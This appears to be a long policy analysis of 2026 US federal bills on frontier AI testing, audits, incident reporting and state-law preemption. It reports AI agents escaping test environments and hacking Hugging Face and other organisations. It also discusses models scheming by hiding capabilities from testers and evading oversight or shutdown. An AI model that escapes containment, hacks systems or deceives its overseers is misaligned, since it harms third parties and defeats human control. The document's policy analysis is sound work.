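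CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says differing state rules can conflict. Some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Small firms may leave a state rather than sort out such conflicts. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

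The cost argument is much weaker for frontier models. Most of the state laws concern matters such as health care, elections and government use. New York's final rules resemble California's, and both fall most heavily on large developers, which can afford to comply with two similar laws. Cruz's staff made a better argument for preemption in a fact sheet for the Senate Commerce Committee, which said that one state should not set AI rules for the whole country. The effects of an AI system that escaped its developer's control would not be confined to one state either. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But this is an argument for a strong federal law, and the moratorium contained no federal safeguards.

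Opponents argue that preemption without such a law would remove the only binding rules on frontier developers. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the moratorium would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return". The Center for American Progress adds that the industry helped create the patchwork of state laws, because many of the companies now complaining about it opposed federal privacy bills that would have set a single standard.

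This case has a weakness too, because the state rules on frontier models are thin. Neither California nor New York requires an outside test before release. Under preemption, the public would therefore lose some information about companies' safety plans and serious incidents. States would also be unable to add testing requirements later, which could matter more as models improve. At a panel in December, Fiefia said of one proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

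### Why testing rules depend on preemption

Leading the Future's donors most need Congress to preempt state AI laws, which it cannot do without Democratic votes. Supporters of mandatory testing need Republican votes, and in exchange they can offer to give up some state authority. In June, a commentator writing for the pro-business legal group WLF (2026) concluded that preemption would require bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

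Two weeks earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed terms for that exchange. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

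The timing of such a trade also favours the industry. A freeze can start the day a bill becomes law, but audits must wait until somebody defines them. Schruers himself said lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Unless the bill delayed the freeze, states could lose their powers for months or years before the first federal audit.

The failed executive attempts helped preserve the proposed exchange of preemption for testing requirements. If a court had accepted the Justice Department's theory, companies would have won preemption without agreeing to any testing. In late November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Each new state law increased what the industry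 stood to gain from a deal.

The election allowed Democrats to demand better terms. Trahan now wants the successor to the June draft, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws, which would give Schruers' members much less than a freeze would. Schruers told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted one harmonised approach. A federal minimum that states can exceed does not guarantee that. Democrats will still need a few Republican votes in the Senate, and those senators could ask for stronger preemption in exchange for supporting a testing law.

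## Bills on mandatory testing and loss of control

Any proposal to trade preemption for mandatory testing has to specify the tests. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) tried to do so on 29 September 2025, when Leading the Future was a month old and Public First had not yet started. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would have the Department of Energy test the most capable models, and at least one later bill follows its design closely.

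### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

The Act would cover anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its duties would begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run. The developer would have to join a new evaluation programme and hand over what the department asks for, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy).

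The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would run classified tests to estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary and threats to critical infrastructure. They would also try to make the model ignore its safeguards, using jailbreaks at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks they found.

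A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, and the Act sets no maximum. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul accepted caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

The department could not, however, block a model for doing badly in testing, because the Act bars release only if the developer has failed to take part or to hand over information. The sponsors wanted to gather evidence before setting rules. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", in case AI that outperforms people at most tasks seemed likely to arrive.

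Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, argued that the demand for information and the fines amount to a regulatory scheme in practice. This is only partly right, because the fines would enforce only participation. The post also noted that the bill provides no new funding, which may be the larger flaw. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill also does not define "participate". If it means finishing the tests, a short-staffed department could accidentally delay every launch, but if it means signing up, developers could release untested models.

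The Act does not mention state laws, so the California and New York laws would have stayed in force. It therefore offered the industry nothing in return for mandatory testing.

### Seven kinds of loss of control

The Act defines a loss-of-control scenario by a list of seven behaviours. A system qualifies if it does any of the following:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
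- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that is harmful to humanity

Only the item on oversight and shutdown concerns people's ability to stop the system. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers a shop's chatbot that offers a refund against its rules as well as an agent that copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown. This breadth would be a serious problem in a liability law. It does less harm here because the definition mainly determines what the testers measure. But an overall probability of an "adverse AI incident" would be close to 100% for every model, so Congress would learn very little from it. The testers would need to report each behaviour separately.

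"Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight. A model that hides its abilities from its developer may also hide them from a government tester, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it does not scheme. Access to the weights helps because testers could study or further train a copy of the model instead of relying on its answers.

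### Two sponsors whom the money could not reach

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had tried that summer to restrict state AI laws. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, surveys the bills likely to matter in the next Congress, but its section on frontier models omits the Act. Unless the bill passes first, it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, in a committee that Democrats will run.

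Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal, the bill's sponsors, was on the ballot in 2026. Senators serve six years, and Hawley last won in 2024 and Blumenthal in 2022, so a super PAC could not help unseat either before 2028. The election spending therefore cannot explain why they wrote the bill. It is also a poor explanation for why the bill stalled, since a hostile chairman is enough to stall a bill.

Public First Action promoted Hawley afterwards, in a $15 million project that opened in July 2026 with more than $7 million of adverts featuring him, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley was the only one of the four not running for office that year, so his adverts are the easiest to accept as pure policy advocacy. They may have been a reward for having already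 taken the position the group wanted.

### Later proposals compared

By the end of November 2026, members of Congress had proposed several more ways to deal with the same risks. The table's entries for the proposals by Warner, Lieu, Cantwell, and Sanders and Casar come from Crowell & Moring. Two of the proposals are called the SAFE AI Act, but they differ in sponsors and content.

| Proposal | Main duty | Regulator | Covers |
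|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Take part in federal testing before release | Department of Energy | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| SAFE AI Act in Senator Mark Warner's framework (July 2026) | A process to test and verify models, and a ban on software that bypasses safety controls | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI models |
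| ATOMIC Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, July 2026) | Open models to tests for nuclear risks | Department of Energy | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI in five years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, September 2026) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until an agency exists | A new federal agency | Systems with listed abilities |
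| AI Kill Switch Act (Representative Ted Lieu) | Keep a technical means of shutting systems down | Department of Homeland Security | "Covered entities" |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over agents | Not named in the firm's summary | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer, November 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties | Not named in the announcement | Frontier models |

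Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which combines audits, incident reports and emergency orders, had advanced further than most of these.

The proposals apply at different stages. Under Cantwell's framework, the government would learn of a loss of control after it happened. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a system shut down after it caused certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown order works only if the company still controls every machine running the system, so it would be least useful in the worst cases. Testing before release could catch the problem earlier if the tests are good enough to reveal it.

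Thresholds are just as important because they determine which developers have any duties. Bills often use 10^26 operations because computing power is easy to measure in advance, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. In the meantime, a company could build a dangerous model just below the threshold.

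Sanders and Casar avoid this by defining superintelligence in terms of what a system can do. Their criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. But checking whether a system meets these criteria requires testing, so even a ban depends on evaluations. If meeting one criterion were enough, some existing models might already be illegal to release, though perhaps none would be if a system had to meet all of them.

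### Which sponsors the networks helped

Leading the Future attacked none of these sponsors, since all its negative ads targeted Alex Bores. Warner was the only senator in the table up for re-election in 2026. Sanders and Cantwell had won new terms in 2024.

Spending in support of candidates is harder to trace. The clearest cases are Public First's support for Maloy and Leading the Future's support for Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's bill. News coverage has not identified Lieu, Sanders, Casar, Warner, Jacobs or Beyer as beneficiaries, but it names only some of the roughly 65 candidates the networks backed.

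Josh Gottheimer, whom both networks courted, has proposed one of the milder bills. His Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, and Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no requirement for developers to submit models for testing. Scott Wiener, who won with Public First's help, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for developers that violate them. He had been writing such rules in California for years, so the network's money probably helped send someone to Washington who already supported them, rather than changing his mind.

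### Celeste Maloy and the nuclear bill

The best case for a link between Public First's money and a testing bill is Maloy, a Utah Republican who received a large sum shortly before she sponsored one. She was previously chief legal counsel in the congressional office of Chris Stewart, Public First's Republican co-founder, and took over his seat when he resigned in 2023.

In 2026 she faced a primary against Phil Lyman, a former state legislator. She looked vulnerable because she had won her previous primary only after a recount, but Deseret News (2026) reported in April that she had $461,900 in cash, while Lyman had raised $4,200. In the first week of June, Defending Our Values, the super PAC that Stewart leads, spent nearly $880,000 on adverts for her. Lyman said of the adverts, "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." Stewart told Deseret News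 that the group had interviewed her about AI legislation like any other candidate before endorsing her. He said his own priorities were privacy, protecting children and "testing models before they're released".

She won by 56,610 votes to 27,385 in the preliminary count, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah Republican Primary* (2026). The network's total of about $950,000 was roughly $17 per vote she received. Given her two-to-one margin and large cash advantage, she would very probably have won without the network's money.

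Five weeks after the primary, on 29 July, Maloy and Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC (AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment) Act. It would direct the Energy Department's national laboratories to test advanced models for nuclear-related risks, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The laboratories would check whether models give out sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. The department would report to Congress within a year, and the programme would run for seven years.

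According to Deseret News, the bill's definition of an AI nuclear incident includes "scheming behavior" relating to weapons or stockpiles. It also includes loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities, but not loss of control of the AI system itself. A model that escaped its developer without involving anything nuclear would fall outside the bill.

Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the newspaper that the bill was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that such decisions would come later. Asked about small companies, which the bill leaves out, he said that testing the largest developers would in effect cover the others, because many smaller models learn from the answers of big ones, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This argument holds up to a point for abilities, since a copy is unlikely to know much nuclear physics that the original did not, but it fails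 for safeguards because a copy may not have the same ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that Public First's spending produced the testing bill, although the timing suggests it did. The bill's design is older than the Public First network. It uses the same department, the same 10^26 definition of advanced AI and the same seven-year limit as the Risk Evaluation Act, and its testing programme has the same name with "Nuclear" added. Maloy's views were not new either. At a debate in June she said she had "worked hard" against White House proposals to stop states from regulating AI, according to Deseret News, and earlier in the year she had been a go-between for Utah legislators and the administration. She explained the bill by saying that people who wanted AI rules to be right without being excessive had approached her, but she did not say who they were.

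Maloy's years working for Stewart could explain her views, her endorsement and her bill. The money may also have made her more confident. A Republican who had recently survived a recount might hesitate to annoy a White House that opposes strict rules, but Maloy knew by July that a well-funded group would defend her.

Maloy went much further on 19 November, 16 days after the general election, when she joined Jacobs and Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in publishing the outline of their SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", an approach known as floor preemption. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

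This is close to what Public First and Anthropic had been asking for, though four months earlier her aide had said that guardrails could wait. The network's adverts do not easily explain that shift, because they had ended long before. Between the two bills, accidents occurred over the summer and her party lost an election.

### The agents that got out

On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (KSL NewsRadio, 2026) carries an Associated Press item that quotes a description of the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during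 tests that staff had set up wrongly. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

The new bills may instead be a response to these events, which their sponsors cite. Jacobs complained that companies were regulating themselves even though their models had escaped from tests and broken into other firms' computers. Beyer also cited "recent AI incidents." These statements are weak evidence, because a politician would be unlikely to credit a super PAC even if it had influenced the bills.

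The contents of the bills are better evidence. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act has a similar aim. Cantwell's list of incidents that companies must report includes loss of control over autonomous agents. These provisions fit what happened in July but don't follow from Public First's four February priorities, which omitted loss of control.

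The incidents also exposed a gap in the Risk Evaluation Act, which penalises release without testing, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Government testers would have had to run similar evaluations and could have had a similar accident. Rules on how developers contain models before release, and a duty to report escapes, would address this more directly.

Demand for testing existed before the incidents, so they don't fully explain it. The Risk Evaluation Act was ten months old when OpenAI made its disclosure. The ATOMIC Act came eight days after the disclosure, so its sponsors had probably already written most of the text. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too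 little to regulate AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, dates Washington's change of attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The incidents seem to have added to an existing trend by widening the range of rules that members would sponsor.

Having sponsors also doesn't guarantee a bill a vote. In July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills drawn from the Obernolte–Trahan draft, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said then that he had not seen "a serious AI bill" come to the floor.

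### Asking instead of requiring

While Congress was drafting legislation, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking developers for early access to their models. The government wanted to vet each model 30 days before its planned release, according to Deseret News. Stewart welcomed the request. Compliance was voluntary, and the order did not specify what would happen if officials objected to what they found.

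Ten days later the administration sent Anthropic a binding export control directive that barred foreigners, on national security grounds, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended both. LawAI, apparently writing about this decision, objected that the government had relied on ad hoc powers never designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that Public First's co-founder Brad Carson has led, claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This case alone does not show a regular practice, and the group has an interest in making a statute look necessary.

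If it is even partly true, though, developers already faced something like a licensing system, without published standards or a right of appeal. They would then have a reason unrelated to either network to want a testing law, because a company that expects officials to intervene anyway is better off with known tests and a deadline.

When the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, two days after the order, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary measure, an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

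Under the accord, a company would choose its own auditor and decide how to respond to a bad result. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the government would do the testing and could fine companies that did not comply, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. Of the three, only the Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline would let officials block a release.

The signatories had given money to both sides of the midterm fight. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had given to Leading the Future, and Anthropic had given to Public First Action. According to Public Citizen, the executives who met Trump that week had also given at least $220 million to his super PAC and associated projects.

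The $220 million may well have bought access, but Trump would probably have wanted a mild accord anyway. He had called for a light national standard in March and had chosen voluntary measures over requirements in June. It is also not clear that every signatory wanted a mild text, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for binding rules by then. The accord may have a more lasting effect on the Senate, where a Republican who is unsure about mandatory testing can now answer that the companies have already agreed to audits.

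## The FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports and emergency orders

The most detailed federal proposal for mandatory outside audits came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a draft in June 2026 and introduced a bill in July. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and chairs the House task force on the subject. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) puts his wealth, which began with a video game company, at close to $100 million. He and Trahan sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee for commerce and trade, but neither has a leadership post on the full committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott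 Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them on both the draft and the bill.

Leading the Future backed Obernolte, a sponsor of mandatory audits, in his June primary. He had little need of the help, since he was rich and Trump had endorsed him several times. He had also spent years trying to write a federal framework for AI, so the money cannot have given him the idea. The network probably valued his support for a single national standard and his influence over any bill. It is less clear whether either network helped the other five sponsors, because news coverage names only some of the roughly 65 candidates the networks backed.

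### From a package to a bill

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, covered subjects ranging from research funding to teacher training. Its Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The ban went well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would cover a California law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content.

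Critics focused on the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Two Massachusetts legislators raised concerns with Trahan directly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Republicans objected too, making up 98 of the 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress that month. A commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), by contrast, treated the three-year limit as a compromise by the sponsors, who had also left general state laws alone.

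Trahan was willing to negotiate. On 9 June she told reporters that she would not have begun the effort unless she thought Congress had to act in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if introduced as one bill, so the sponsors split it up and put the rules on frontier models into a separate bill. They introduced that bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

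### Three sizes of developer

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
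| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As under the Risk Evaluation Act, only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with just under 10^26 operations.

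The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that only the very large developers face the verifier's assessment. A smaller company could therefore set its danger threshold too high, follow its framework and still pass its audit. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this, depending on how strict they were.

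### What counts as safe enough

Under the verifier's cost-benefit test, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. As a hypothetical example, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, would pass easily because the expected damage is $1 billion. The test therefore lets a developer accept more risk to the public when its model is more useful. The benefits are also easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

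Matt Schruers of the tech trade group CCIA had argued that lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit should measure. The sponsors instead would have each would-be verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would license those whose plans looked adequate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that fixed rules would go out of date, whereas competing verifiers can improve their methods. But competition could also weaken audits, since the developer chooses which verifier to hire and may prefer a lenient one. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

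Fathom also praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable, but the bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The only penalty a careless verifier would risk is losing its licence.

A bad assessment would not stop a release. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The government receives both the assessment and the opinion. The bill penalises a developer that does not reply, by up to $1 million a day, but contains no explicit duty to carry out the fixes. Fathom backs the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close known gaps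 early. As written, the bill would let officials do little between reading a worrying report and declaring an emergency.

The Under Secretary's office is another weak point, a criticism made in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill mentions the position mainly in a definition and authorises no money for the office beyond registration fees, which cover only the cost of registration. By contrast, the June package had set aside $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, although for different work.

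### Loss of control: reporting it

The bill deals with loss of control most directly through incident reports. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to believe reasonably that one has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
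- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary also published on LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm. It interprets the third as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That is the natural reading, but H.R. 9925 does not define loss of control, so a developer could decide that an agent that escaped for an hour and then shut down had never been out of control. The Under Secretary could settle this by regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act lists seven behaviours, but the list is broad enough to include trivial faults.

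Even so, the provision is stricter than New York's, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. H.R. 9925 would very probably have required OpenAI to report the July escape of its agents, which New York's rule would not have covered.

The bill also covers models that a company uses internally but has not released, which often include its most capable one. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the licensed verifiers would also have to examine those risks.

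### Loss of control: stopping it

The Commerce Secretary could use a two-stage procedure to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that the evidence supports the order.

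Second, the Secretary may issue a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, but until that order is issued, it can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

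An order also covers modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A company could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists for this to happen include a model evading the control of its developer or user. An escape that harmed nobody would trigger a report, and if the developer was very large, the Under Secretary could demand a new assessment. The escape would justify an emergency order only if officials could show that something far worse was impending, which might be possible after several escapes but would be difficult after the first.

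An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them, but it could not stop a copy of a model on machines that none of them controls. A shutdown order under Ted Lieu's bill would have the same limit. Orders are most useful before a model spreads to such machines, when officials learn from a report or a verifier that a company is about to do something dangerous. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act on it.

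That discretion may trouble Democrats. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports.

### What the July text leaves out

Unlike the Risk Evaluation Act, H.R. 9925 would not require the government to test a model before release. A developer could publish its report on a new model when it releases the model. The bill also sets no standards for containing a model during testing, which is when the summer's accidents happened. The Under Secretary could perhaps add some through the minimum requirements for frameworks, but would not have to.

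In August, Subramanyam tried to close this gap by pressing for containment language, and he urged the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He had called the bill "not perfect" when he co-sponsored it. The bill also gives victims of an escaped system no new right to sue its developer. Trahan addressed this in a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act.

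The emergency power in Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps since April already amount to a licensing regime in practice, although an executive order disclaimed one. Under the bill, a company could sue to block an informal restriction of this kind. An official could still try to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping a model out of foreign hands, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

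### What happens to state laws

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bar has no end date. The June draft covered far more subjects, but its bar would have expired after three years.

States could still do four things:

- apply general laws that do not single out AI developers
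- regulate how businesses and users deploy AI, as long as they put no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models
- protect minors from harms caused by AI systems
- set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI

California could therefore require parental controls on chatbots or prosecute a developer for fraud, but it could not require an independent test before release.

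In return, state attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue developers for penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

A court could read the word "new" as sparing duties that states had already enacted. The LessWrong post on the implementing office describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws, but the sponsors meant more than that. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause is "aimed" at. If the bill passed in this form, companies and states would probably spend its first years arguing about this in court.

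The clause would bind states as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier to hire one. The licensing rules alone could take 180 days, so it would be about 18 months at best before every such company had to have a verifier. The emergency power would start at once, but routine oversight could be weaker than under the state laws for a year or more.

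### Who wanted which version

The July bill doesn't exactly match either network's stated aims. Leading the Future has asked for a national framework, and the bill would create one with mandatory audits. In January, the director of Leading the Future's nonprofit signed a letter asking for temporary preemption first and federal rules later. The June draft was closer to that request than the July bill, though it also required audits.

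Public First's original test was whether Congress had adopted adequate safeguards. The July bill could pass it, because the bill would require outside audits of frontier models, which neither California nor New York does. In its post-election memo, the network said states should be left free to make their own rules, a position that is harder to reconcile with Section 9(b).

Anthropic published its own demands two days before Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925. The bill contains a version of most of them, including independent evaluation and a government power to block models. But Anthropic wanted officials to be able to act on a serious risk of catastrophic harm, while the bill requires an imminent risk. The overlap could equally reflect lobbying by Anthropic or two groups drawing on the same ideas, many of which were already in state law.

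OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, though this was not an endorsement of everything in the bill. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that month that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. "We need to get Jay's legislation done," he said. The Los Angeles Times commentary predicted that neither safety advocates nor big companies would be entirely happy with the bill. In the same piece, Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville AI researcher known for his pessimism about controlling AI, called the bill a "positive step".

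The disagreement over audits had therefore narrowed by the autumn, at least in public. Much of the remaining fight was over state laws.

### The November rewrite

In November Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet signed on to her changes. The table compares the three versions. Its last column relies on Lau and colleagues' account of the Politico report.

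| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Three-year freeze on rules for developing models | No end date, but limited to three areas of catastrophic-risk rules | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| Outside review | Twice-yearly audits of four named companies | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
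| Incident reports | Large developers report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers report four kinds of incident | Wider reporting |
| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Lead sponsor | Not signed on |

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The risk is that people understand each generation less well than the last, because they did less of the work. The July bill's reports on internal use would reveal some of this, but they concern catastrophic risks and might not show how much of the development a model was doing. A company could in principle build several generations before releasing one. With disclosure, the government would know this was happening, and an auditor could check whether people were still reviewing the work.

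Under floor preemption, New York could keep a reporting rule stricter than the federal one and add a testing requirement later. Developers would again face different duties in different states, which Obernolte's side wanted to prevent. Courts would also have to decide which rule is stricter when, for example, one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more incidents.

### Why the text changed

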